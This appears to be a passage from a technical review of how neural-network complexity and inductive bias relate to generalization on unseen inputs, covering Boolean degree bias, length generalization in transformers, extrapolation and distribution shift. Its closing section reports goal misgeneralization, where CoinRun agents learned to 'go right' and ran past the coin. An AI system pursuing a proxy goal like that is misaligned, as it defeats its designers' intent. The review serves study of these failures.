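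In later work, Munn and colleagues measured the geometric complexity of a network's internal representation, the numbers that enter its final layer. They compared it with neural collapse, in which examples from one class cluster tightly while different classes stay apart. In VGG-13 networks trained on CIFAR-10, larger learning rates, smaller batches and stronger weight penalties all lowered the complexity and increased neural collapse. Lower complexity also coincided with higher test accuracy. The link between complexity and collapse also appeared on other image datasets and in ResNets. Networks with lower complexity after their initial training adapted better to new classes from a few examples.

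Their theory assumes that the data distribution satisfies a Poincaré inequality,

Var(v) ≤ c · E[‖∇v‖²],

for every differentiable function v and some constant c. A function that is nearly flat across such a distribution cannot vary much over it. Munn and colleagues consider this a mild assumption for typical data. However, no finite c exists if the support consists of separate clusters, as the earlier example of a function that is constant on each cluster shows. If only a thin bridge of rare inputs joins the clusters, c can be finite but enormous, and low on-data complexity then guarantees little.

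### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent work gives reasons to be cautious about correlations between complexity and test error. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 networks on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and computed a multilayer version of the path norm, which uses only the weights and so has no measurement region. With one optimizer, the norm started near 10⁵ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, another optimizer, it was near 0.1 and had no steady trend. When they reduced Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001, the norm returned to between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and fell by four orders of magnitude as data increased. Test error barely differed between the three setups.

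A bound based on the earlier P(S), the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, did track test error in their experiments. It ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty and rose smoothly with the share of corrupted labels. It depends on the network only through its outputs at the training inputs. But it measures how well an architecture suits a dataset, so it has the same value for two networks that share an architecture and training set but were trained differently.

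A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 study that evaluates one complexity measure in several regions and compares each version with test error. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) is related but varies the test images instead. It computes every measure on ordinary CIFAR-10 data and uses each one to choose among trained networks, aiming for a small drop from training accuracy to accuracy on corrupted or perturbed images. On a scale where 0 is the best available choice and 1 the worst, choosing the network with the lowest input-gradient norm scored 0.135 on average, compared with 0.178 for choosing by accuracy on held-out clean images and 0.394 for choosing at random. Sensitivity measured on ordinary data was therefore informative even about altered images, but the paper does not compare it with sensitivity measured on the altered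 images or on static.

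## Unseen parts of a finite domain: Boolean functions and sequences

Inputs outside the support don't affect the risk, but they matter once a network receives some. When the domain is small and finite, as in the seven-bit experiments, researchers can check exactly how a network has extended the function to them. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, train networks on every input in one part of a domain and test them on the rest, where only inductive bias determines the outputs.

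### The degree of a Boolean function

A Boolean function takes a list of d bits. If we write each bit as 1 or −1, every such function is a weighted sum of products of its variables, in exactly one way:

f(x) = Σ_T f̂(T) χ_T(x).

Here T runs over all subsets of the variables, χ_T(x) is the product of the variables in T (or 1 if T is empty), and the coefficient f̂(T) is the average of f(x)χ_T(x) over all 2ᵈ inputs. The sum is called the Fourier–Walsh expansion of f. For example, the majority vote of three bits is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

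The degree of a function is the number of variables in the largest product with a nonzero coefficient, which is 3 for the majority vote. The degree profile lists the sum of squared coefficients at each degree, from the highest to the lowest. For the majority vote it is (¼, 0, ¾, 0). A function is simpler than another if its first entry is smaller, whatever the later entries are. If the first entries are equal, the next entries are compared, and so on.

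Both are whole-domain measures, because every coefficient is an average over all inputs. They can differ greatly from description length. For example, parity, which here is the product of all d bits, has a short description but the highest possible degree. Several polynomials can match the same function on part of the domain, so a natural on-data measure is the lowest degree among them.

### An interpolant that is wrong on every unseen input

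Let the target be x₁x₂, and suppose the training set contains only inputs with x₂ = −x₁. The target is always −1 on those inputs, so it has degree 0 there, although it has degree 2 on the whole domain.

Training shows the pairs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and leaves out (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Four functions of these two bits fit the training data and always return 1 or −1:

| Interpolant | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (−1, −1) | Degree profile |
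|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| ½(−1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂) | 1 | −1 | (¼, ½, ¼) |
| ½(−1 − x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂) | −1 | 1 | (¼, ½, ¼) |
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |

The constant has the lowest degree profile, even if we allow outputs other than 1 and −1, and it is wrong on every unseen input. The target has the highest profile of the four. A learner that picked one of the four at random would be right on half of the unseen inputs on average, so preferring simplicity over the whole domain is worse here than having no preference. The constant is still a reasonable guess, since it fits all the training data.

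Abbe and colleagues give a similar example with a majority vote among three voters. Suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote no (−1) in the training data. The lowest-degree interpolant is then ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃), which has degree 2. If voters 1 and 2 both vote no and voter 3 votes yes, it returns 1 (yes), even though the majority voted no.

### Why random features favor low degree

Abbe and colleagues prove their main theorem for the random features model, a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights stay at their random initial values while the output weights are trained. The theorem assumes that the target depends on only a fixed number of the d input bits. As the number of neurons goes to infinity, and then d does, gradient descent starting from zero output weights converges to the interpolant with the lowest degree profile.

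The proof shows that each kind of product has a price. In the output of a random neuron, the squared coefficient of a given product of k variables averages about d^(−k). To build that product with a coefficient of 1, the output weights need a squared norm of about dᵏ. Gradient descent from zero finds the interpolant with the smallest norm, so it approximately minimizes

Σ_T d^|T| f̂(T)²,

where |T| is the number of variables in T.

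In the x₁x₂ example, the function u·x₁x₂ − (1 − u) fits the training data for any u. Its penalty is d²u² + (1 − u)², which is lowest at u = 1/(d² + 1). With d = 15 bits, and ignoring constant factors, the learned function's coefficient on x₁x₂ is only 1/226, and its output on the unseen inputs is −0.99 when it should be 1.

The activation function has to express every degree up to the number of relevant bits, and ReLU does not quite do so. With ReLU neurons, a product of three variables is about as hard to express as a product of four. Abbe and colleagues trained a model with ReLU neurons on x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅ with x₀ fixed at 1. It replaced x₀x₁x₂ with x₁x₂, as the rule predicts, but split the other term equally between x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅.

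Two further theorems cover networks without activation functions, which can learn only linear targets. The only way to simplify such a target is to treat a bit that never changes in the training data as part of the constant term. Abbe and colleagues prove that gradient descent from small initial weights does this in networks that process each bit separately, and in two-layer fully connected networks under a condition on the initial weights. None of the theorems covers transformers.

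### What transformers and other networks learned

The evidence for transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained an encoder-only transformer, in which every token can attend to every other, on 15-bit inputs. When the target was x₁x₂ and training left out all inputs with x₁ = x₂ = −1, the transformer learned a function close to x₁ + x₂ − 1. On the withheld inputs this function equals −3, while the target equals 1. The transformer also came close to the lowest-degree interpolant for two other targets. Both a fully connected network with four hidden layers and a wide two-layer network were less biased toward low degree and kept part of the high-degree term. Large learning rates could increase that part.

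Small changes to the architecture can also affect which function is learned. Abbe and colleagues trained models with causal attention, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. They also removed the position embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's place. The targets were products of two out of 16 bits, with one of the two fixed at 1 during training. When the target was the product of the first two bits, the learned function gave that product a weight of 0.55 if the first bit was fixed and −0.02 if the second was. Restoring the position embeddings lowered the 0.55 to 0.17.

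Training can use what is already known about the target. One target was a sum of 15 products arranged in a cycle, and the transformer's error on it was 8.14. The lowest-degree interpolant has a mean squared error of 8 over the whole domain, so the transformer had learned roughly that function. When Abbe and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the output after the bits were reordered, the error fell to 0.95.

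In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) built knowledge of which bits matter into a transformer's attention. On two-bit parity, an ordinary transformer was right on all seen inputs and none of the unseen ones. With a trainable mask that steered attention toward the two relevant bits from the start, it was right on all seen and unseen inputs in all five runs. Setting the initial weights to produce the same attention pattern left accuracy on unseen inputs at 0%. Ma and colleagues explain that training can erase a pattern stored in those weights, whereas the mask persists. Because the mask specifies which bits interact, the experiment shows how to correct the bias when the structure of the answer is known, but leaves open whether a transformer could find that structure alone.

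*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports that transformers recovered a rule based on XOR, the two-bit parity function, for a pattern missing from their training data. The paper acknowledges that transformers often fall back on pattern matching but concludes that the architecture isn't limited to it.

Degree also appears in theory about ordinary test error. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) derives a bound with a term proportional to the number of products in the target times the cube of their degree. The bound assumes that training finds weights at least as small, and a minimum at least as flat, as those of a transformer constructed by hand.

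### Integers instead of bits

The rule depends on how the inputs are written. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, gave a transformer 15 tokens that could each be −1, 0 or 1. The target was again x₁x₂, and in every training input at least one of x₁ and x₂ was 1. The lowest-degree interpolant is x₁ + x₂ − 1, as it was for bits. The transformer instead learned coefficients close to those of

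½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

which has degree 4. This polynomial looks complicated, but on these tokens it equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂. If one of them is 1, the smaller one is also their product, so the function fits the training data.

| Unseen pair | Target | Lowest-degree interpolant | Learned function |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, −1) or (−1, 0) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
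| (−1, −1) | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The transformer's extension was still wrong on most unseen pairs, but it was simple by a measure other than degree.

The learning rate complicates the comparison with the Boolean experiments. Pushkin and colleagues obtained these coefficients using a learning rate ten times that of Abbe and colleagues and training for longer. At the lower rate, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps, although the weight on x₁x₂ was clearly not going to zero. In another experiment, with tokens from −2 to 2, the target was the constant 1 and x₁ was always 1 in training. The transformer did learn the lowest-degree interpolant in that case, which is the constant 1.

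Random features with the activation (1 + z)² failed on that same constant target, converging to the linear function (2x₁ + 3)/5. Pushkin and colleagues prove that the rule holds again if the tokens are roots of unity, complex numbers spaced evenly around a circle. Bits are a special case, because 1 and −1 are the square roots of unity. They also prove a version for ordinary real inputs, but only as the random hidden weights shrink toward zero.

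### The AND of twenty bits

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) found a Boolean target for which assuming low degree leads to the wrong prediction. The target is the AND of 20 bits, now written as 0 and 1, so it is 1 only if every bit is 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1. Half of the training examples were all ones, and the others had a single 0 among the first 15 bits. The test examples had a single 0 among the last five bits.

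A bit that never changes in training cannot help fit the data, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the lowest-degree interpolant never depends on such bits. Here that interpolant is x₁ + … + x₁₅ − 14, which equals 1 on every test string and would be right only half the time, while the transformer was right every time.

Their explanation uses a different measure of complexity, the length of a program that a transformer can run. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. A RASP program can transform each token separately or combine information from selected earlier tokens, as attention does, but it cannot loop. RASP-L is a restricted version meant to include only operations that transformers learn easily, and it forbids most arithmetic on positions, for example. Zhou and colleagues propose that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program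 that fits the training data.

One line of RASP-L computes the AND of all the bits by looking for a 0 anywhere earlier in the sequence. Ignoring the last five bits would need an extra instruction, so the shortest program is the intended one, even though the function it computes has degree 20. RASP-L can also take the minimum of selected tokens, so program length might help explain the result with integers, although x₁ + x₂ − 1 also has a short program.

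The AND experiment is narrow, since its training data contain only 16 distinct strings out of about a million and its test adds five new ones. Abbe and colleagues regard it as a boundary case because every bit is relevant to the target. In their own experiments, a transformer trained on the parity of four bits with one of them fixed almost recovered the full parity when there were no other bits, but learned the lowest-degree interpolant when the input also included a few irrelevant bits. Causal attention may also be part of the explanation, because Zhou and colleagues used it and it weakened the low-degree bias for some bit positions in Abbe and colleagues' experiments. Zhou and colleagues see no contradiction, since neither group claims that its rule holds in every setting.

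### Longer sequences

Sequences longer than any in the training data are another unseen part of the domain, and accuracy on them is called length generalization. The same transformer weights can process sequences of many lengths, so a transformer trained on short sequences also produces outputs for longer ones. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that these outputs will probably be correct if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out shorter programs that fail on longer sequences.

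They trained transformers from scratch on several tasks:

| Task | Short RASP-L program | Result on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect up to length 150 after training up to 60 |
| Copying distinct tokens | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Copying strings of two repeated tokens | No | Failure |
| Addition | No | Chance level at five or more tokens beyond the training length |
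| Parity | No | Chance level at five or more tokens beyond the training length |
| Parity with written intermediate steps | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |

Failures on addition and parity were already well known, and Zhou and colleagues designed RASP-L to exclude operations that are hard for transformers, so those rows are weak evidence for the conjecture. The last row is stronger evidence because it comes from an intervention. Ordinary parity requires the network to track a running total through the whole string in one pass, but when the network writes down the total after each 1, every new token depends on a single simple step. Zhou and colleagues also correctly predicted a failure. For the task of finding the most frequent token, they wrote out intermediate steps that look natural to people but need a longer program, and length generalization got worse.

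The conjecture is hard to apply because finding the shortest RASP-L program for a training set is probably intractable. It also does not predict how far beyond the training length a network will succeed.

Degree offers another explanation of the trouble with parity. Abbe and colleagues fix the number of bits and use the number of −1s as the length. If training includes only inputs with at most r of them, exactly one function of degree r or less fits. For the parity of k bits, with k greater than r, they prove that the squared error of the lowest-degree interpolant is more than the square of the binomial coefficient C(k − 1, r). For k = 15 and r = 10, this bound is about a million, while a network that always returned 0 would have an error of 1. As r decreased, a fully connected network trained on such data put less weight on the full product and more on low-degree terms.

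The same bias can be useful in training. Abbe and colleagues trained a fully connected network on the parity of 30 bits, starting with inputs that had few −1s and gradually adding others. The network learned the function, while an identical one trained on examples in ordinary order failed even with 100,000 examples.

### From low to high dimension

String length can be a poor measure of problem size. The string "1+1234=" is shorter than "123+1230=", but both need four columns of digits. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, therefore describe each problem by a hidden list with one entry for each unit of size, such as one pair of digits for each column. The training lists lie in a low-dimensional space, and the test lists lie in a space with more dimensions. A learner cannot tell from short problems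 how the extra entries affect the answer. Chen and colleagues prove that, averaged over all functions that agree with the training data, every learner does equally well on the larger space.

In the Boolean version, the extra bits are always 1 during training. The lowest-degree interpolant ignores them, so it fails for every target that depends on them. But Chen and colleagues also show that the lowest-degree interpolant depends on which coordinates are multiplied to form its terms. A model that first converts its input to other coordinates can favor low degree in those coordinates and thus extend the same data differently.

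If the target is 4x₁ + 3x₂ and x₂ is fixed at 1, the lowest-degree interpolant in the original variables is 4x₁ + 3, which is wrong by 6 whenever x₂ = −1. If the model instead receives only z = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, the simplest fit is 5z, which is the target. Chen and colleagues use this target as an example but let the model keep a second coordinate, 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂, and state that it still recovers the target. This cannot be right under their definition, because in those two coordinates 4x₁ + 3 has a total squared weight of 16 at degree 1 and the target has 25, so the wrong function is still simpler. The benefit comes from discarding a direction, which also prevents the model from representing many other targets.

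Position embeddings can impose a similar restriction. Chen and colleagues analyze a simplified attention layer whose weights depend only on positions. If each position has its own learned embedding, the weights for positions beyond the training length stay at zero. If a weight instead depends only on the distance between two positions, longer sequences reuse the weights trained on short ones, and the layer generalizes if and only if every distance that the target needs occurs in training. They also designed a variant that measures distances to markers such as the plus sign. After learning four-digit addition with the digits reversed, a transformer with this variant could add five-digit numbers, a modest extension of one digit, while one with ordinary distance embeddings failed.

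### How long the training sequences must be

More recently, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied an ideal learner in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. It fits every input up to length n/2 with a transformer that accepts inputs up to length n. Among the transformers that fit, it picks one with a nearly minimal penalty for layers, heads, numerical precision, large weights and attention between distant positions. If a single algorithm with restricted use of positions computes the target at every length, this learner is correct up to length n once n is large enough. Ordinary training has no such penalty, although Huang and colleagues argue that standard initialization has a similar effect on attention between distant positions.

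To find out which tasks qualify, they use C-RASP, a variant of RASP built around counting. A C-RASP program can check, for example, whether a string contains more a's than b's. Whether C-RASP can define a language predicts experimental results well. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate on strings of up to 500 for languages that C-RASP can define, and got steadily worse for the others.

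The theorem does not say how large n has to be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) studies learners that see every input up to some computable length and must then be right at all lengths. If any learner can do this for a class of functions, then so can one that picks the least complex interpolant. Simplicity over the whole domain is therefore an optimal guide to longer sequences, as long as the learner measures it in the right language and has long enough training sequences. (In general, finding the least complex interpolant is computationally intractable.)

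The length of training strings needed depends on when different programs start to disagree. If two programs give the same answers up to length N and differ later, no training set of strings up to that length can separate them. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that no algorithm can compute a sufficient N from the size of a C-RASP program, even when counting operations are nested only two deep. Such an algorithm would make it possible to decide whether a program accepts at least one string, by trying every string up to length N. But C-RASP programs can use symbol counts to check whole-number solutions of polynomial equations, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such equations have a solution. The required length therefore grows faster than any computable function of program size. For transformers with fixed numerical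 precision, Yang and colleagues prove that an exponential length is enough and, in the worst case, necessary.

These are worst cases, and real transformers often generalize to longer sequences after training on fairly short ones. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) narrows the gap with a polynomial bound on the compressed length of the training strings, under which a long run of repeated blocks counts as short. All of these results assume an ideal learner. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) describes comparable bounds for gradient-based training as a major task for future work, possibly starting with one-layer transformers.

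## Continuous inputs outside the training data: extrapolation and distribution shift

A network that takes 15 bits has only 32,768 possible inputs, so researchers can check every one that training left out. Nobody can do this for photographs or text. Measuring a network's complexity over its whole domain is an imperfect substitute, because low complexity does not guarantee good behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

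### The argument from coverage

Out-of-distribution inputs lie outside the support of the data distribution. Unlike on-data complexity, whole-domain complexity covers these inputs, so it should predict what the network does on them.

The first step is roughly right. Some shifts only make rare inputs common, but a classifier trained on photographs and then used on pencil sketches receives inputs that had almost no probability under the training distribution.

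The second step fails for averages. Nearly all of the domain looks like static, so sketches, blurred photographs and photographs from a new camera have almost no weight in a whole-domain average. The mean squared slope on sketches could rise from 1 to 1,000 without noticeably changing the whole-domain average.

The maximum slope over the whole domain bounds the slope at every input, but it gives little information about the function at any particular input. In the ResNet18 that Khromov and Singh measured, the steepest slope they found at a training image was 279, so the Lipschitz constant over the whole domain is at least 279. A constant that large allows the raw outputs to change by up to 279 when an image moves a distance of 1, which is enough to reverse nearly any prediction.

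Whole-domain complexity might still predict behavior on sketches because the network uses the same weights everywhere. In the networks that Gamba and colleagues studied, slopes on static and on photographs rose and fell together as width changed. But static would then be useful as a proxy for sketches, regardless of how much of the domain it fills.

### Smoothness at shifted inputs

The alternative is to measure complexity on the shifted distribution. Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, did this for 3,222 networks that classify images, product reviews or pairs of sentences. For each input from a new source, they made ten altered versions and recorded the class the network predicted for each. Smoothness at that input is the share of the ten that fall in the most common class, so it is 0.8 if eight get the same label. The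 calculation does not require correct labels.

They then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the networks' smoothness with their accuracy on the same source. For images, the correlation was 0.75 on new sources, only slightly lower than the 0.79 on the training source. For RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, it was 0.83 on reviews from new product categories.

Measures based only on the size of the weights, the closest in the study to a whole-domain measure, had correlations close to zero or negative. In the experiments of Gamba and colleagues, the product of the layer norms tracked test error, but those networks differed only in width. Ng and colleagues also varied depth, batch size, dropout and other settings.

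The correlation also depended on the choice of neighborhood. The correlation of 0.75 came from applying a random mix of standard image edits. With only mirror-image flips and crops, it was 0.20. For text, the correlation rose and then fell as the researchers corrupted more of each sentence. The hardest test used clinical notes, which are full of medical terms that the training text lacked. Three careful ways of rewriting sentences gave correlations of 0.46 to 0.54 for RoBERTa, while replacing random words gave 0.01. For smaller convolutional networks, no method gave a correlation above 0.25.

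The main limitation of this approach is that one has to know the shift in advance. Someone who expects sketches can collect some, without labels, and measure smoothness on them, but nobody can collect a sample for a shift they didn't foresee. Measuring along a path toward the shift requires less prior knowledge, since one can rotate digits by increasing angles or add increasing amounts of noise, but someone still has to choose the direction.

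A network that gives every input the same label would also score a perfect 1. Ng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their networks to a similar loss, usually at about 99% training accuracy, and discarding those that did not reach it.

### Strings of tokens

A language model's domain is every string of tokens that fits in its input. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁰⁷ strings of length 40, and nearly all of them are gibberish. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) sample prompts from these strings. They draw 200 random numbers, convert them into 40 points in the embedding space of some language model, and replace each point with the nearest token. They then estimate how often the model under test responds with at least 20,000 tokens, a costly failure.

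This measures behavior rather than complexity, but it depends on the choice of inputs in the same way. The table gives the estimated probability of such a response for prompts from the tested model's own embedding space and for prompts from the embedding space of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B.

| Model under test | Own embedding space | Qwen3-0.6B embedding space |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
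| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

For Nemotron, the two estimates differ by a factor of 59, and for Mistral their order is reversed. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading the figures as failure rates in ordinary use. An average complexity over "all strings" would have the same weakness, because it would describe whatever gibberish the sampling method produced. Some inputs may also never reach the model. When Eshra and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts.

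*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses specified shifts instead, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign in a question about prices. It uses the internal mechanisms that produce a model's answer to predict whether the answer will be correct, and evaluates these predictions on both ordinary and altered prompts.

### Straight lines away from the data

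We can derive part of a ReLU network's behavior on remote inputs without sampling them. Along the ray of points tv, where v is a fixed direction and t is the distance from the origin in units of v, a first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b computes ReLU(t(w·v) + b). This neuron switches on or off at most once as t grows. Beyond the last of these switches, every first-layer output is an affine function of t. Each second-layer neuron can then switch at most once more, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The output of a finite ReLU network along any ray is therefore an affine function of t once t is large enough.

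This argument does not determine how far out the straight line begins or what its slope is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove a sharper result for networks with one hidden layer trained on squared error. They assume the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns by infinitesimal steps. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression with a fixed kernel. In this regime, the network's average slope between t and t + h satisfies

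|(f((t + h)v) − f(tv))/h − β| ≤ C/t,

where β is a limiting slope and C a constant, both of which depend on the training data and the direction v. Doubling the distance halves the bound on the remaining error.

A low-curvature minimum alone leaves the function free beyond the data, as function A showed, so the starting weights and the path of training are essential to this result. In experiments with finite networks of various depths and widths, Xu and colleagues found that predictions became almost straight just outside the training range. A linear fit always explained more than 99% of the variance. (This is a looser standard than it seems, since a linear fit explains 99.3% of the variance of x² between 1 and 2.)

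A function that becomes linear far from the data is about as simple as possible there, and it is usually wrong. Suppose a network has learned x² between −1 and 1 and continues beyond 1 with the slope it has at that edge, which is 2. At x = 10, it returns 19 instead of 100. Xu and colleagues trained networks that failed outside the data on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. With suitable settings, their networks succeeded on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which has creases but is linear along every ray from the origin.

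They also prove that straight-line extrapolation is correct under certain conditions. If the target is β·x for some fixed vector β, and the support of the training data contains a connected set that meets every direction from the origin, the learned function converges to the target everywhere as the sample grows. In d dimensions, 2d carefully chosen examples are enough, with one in each of d perpendicular directions and one opposite each of those. In one dimension, this means one example on each side of the origin. In experiments, errors were much larger when some coordinates were positive in every training input or one coordinate was fixed.

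How a network extrapolates depends on where the input lies and on the activation function. In *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Kim (2025) finds quadratic rather than linear extrapolation for inputs close to the origin. Activation functions other than the ReLU need separate study. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a network that used the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Its predictions diverged from the target on both sides, even though a single GELU neuron levels off on one side.

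Layer normalization, a common network component, prevents this unlimited growth. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the values by a constant has no effect. Far out on a ray, moving farther mostly multiplies the values by a constant. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that, in the kernel regime, a single layer normalization keeps the network's expected output within a finite bound at every input. Without one, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. In their experiments on sine, linear and quadratic targets, ordinary networks continued in a straight line and normalized ones leveled off. Leveling off is safer if huge outputs are dangerous, but the straight line was correct for the linear target.

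### Drift toward a constant

When a classifier's raw outputs are linear along a ray, the difference between two of them can keep growing, and the softmax then turns it into near-certainty. With two classes, a difference of 10 gives the leading class a probability of 0.99995. Rocha and colleagues cite a result by Hein and colleagues that ReLU networks can be arbitrarily confident far from the data.

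Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that, on many realistic shifts, predictions tended to move toward a single constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was often close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the fixed output with the lowest average training loss. That output is the mean label for squared error and the share of each class in the training set for cross-entropy, so a classifier that moves toward it becomes less confident rather than more confident.

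They tested image and text networks on eight datasets, with shifts such as noise, blur, sketches and reviews by new users. They measured the size of each shift by training a simple classifier to distinguish shifted inputs from training inputs. The more accurately the classifier did this, the closer the network's predictions usually were to the constant.

Kang and colleagues base their explanation on the finding that the weight matrices in later layers respond mainly to the few directions that training inputs produce. A shifted input produces values that lie partly outside those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. What remains comes mostly from the biases. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the optimal constant. They also prove, for deep ReLU networks under simplifying assumptions, that the signal can easily collapse in this way.

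A small example shows how this is compatible with linear extrapolation. Let the training inputs be (x₁, 0), with x₁ spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let the learned function be 3x₁ + 0.5. The second coordinate is always 0 in training, so gradient descent that starts with zero weight on it never changes that weight. Stretching the input (1, 0) tenfold raises the output from 3.5 to 30.5. Turning it to (0, 1) gives 0.5, the mean training label. Xu and colleagues study stretching, where inputs move outward along a ray. A rotated or sketched image has pixel values in the usual range but a different pattern, which is more like turning the input than stretching it.

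Predictions do not always drift toward the constant. Adversarial digits moved predictions farther from the constant and produced larger signals than ordinary digits did. A network that estimates age from photographs of faces drifted toward the constant under blur but away from it under speckled noise. It predicted higher ages for noisier images, perhaps because it treated uneven texture as wrinkles. The adversarial digits and the noisy faces both contained more of what the network responds to.

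A network whose output has drifted to a constant is extremely simple at the shifted inputs, but it no longer distinguishes between them. This can be useful if the constant is a cautious answer. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible choice, which was 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant prediction favors declining. These networks declined more often as the shift grew, while ordinary classifiers almost never declined.

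Language models have a similar default, but it depends on the answers attached to unfamiliar questions in the finetuning data. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) finetuned copies of Llama 2 7B that differed only in these answers. As multiple-choice test questions became less familiar, one copy approached equal probabilities for the four options, and another approached 50% for B and 50% for C.

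### One simple feature and many complex ones

In other shifts, each part of the input is familiar but the combination is new. Xu and colleagues give the example of camels that appear only in deserts in the training data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built datasets to test which features a network relies on when several predict the label (*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, 2020).

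One dataset has 50 features, each of which is enough to determine the label. In the simple feature, positive numbers mean one class and negative numbers the other. In each of the 49 complex features, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. (The researchers also rotated the data, so no single input coordinate held a feature by itself.)

They then randomized one group of features at a time, replacing each feature's value in every test example with one drawn independently of the label. The feature kept its usual range of values but no longer carried information about the label. They scored how well the network still separated the classes, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance.

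| Test data | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 |
| Simple feature randomized | 0.5 |
| All complex features randomized | 1.0 |

Three types of network gave this result, and it also held with 249 complex features and one simple one. But when Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy. For a related dataset with one simple and one three-band feature, they prove that gradient descent makes the weights on the simple feature larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs.

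They repeated the test with images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy and relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

Low complexity over the whole domain is not enough to predict how these networks will perform under a shift. A boundary that uses only the simple feature is a single flat cut through the entire input space, so it gets the best possible score on a measure that counts the boundary's pieces. A network with this boundary is perfect if the shift stops the complex features from predicting the label, but no better than chance if it does the same to the simple feature. Predicting the network's accuracy requires knowing which features will stay reliable,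 as in the task with digits and colored bands described earlier.

The preference for the simple feature can even reduce in-distribution accuracy. In another version of the data, the simple feature was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so it could give at most 95% accuracy, while every complex feature could give 100%. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple feature and reached about 95% on test data, even after an extensive search over training settings. These datasets are artificial, and their features are much easier to separate than those of natural images. Shah and colleagues conjecture that their results apply more widely.

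### Two goals that agree in training

The same ambiguity affects reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses actions and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right end of the level.

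By the end of training, the agents were good at reaching the coin. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agents still avoided obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" require the same behavior in every training level, and the agents had learned something closer to "go right". This kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralization.

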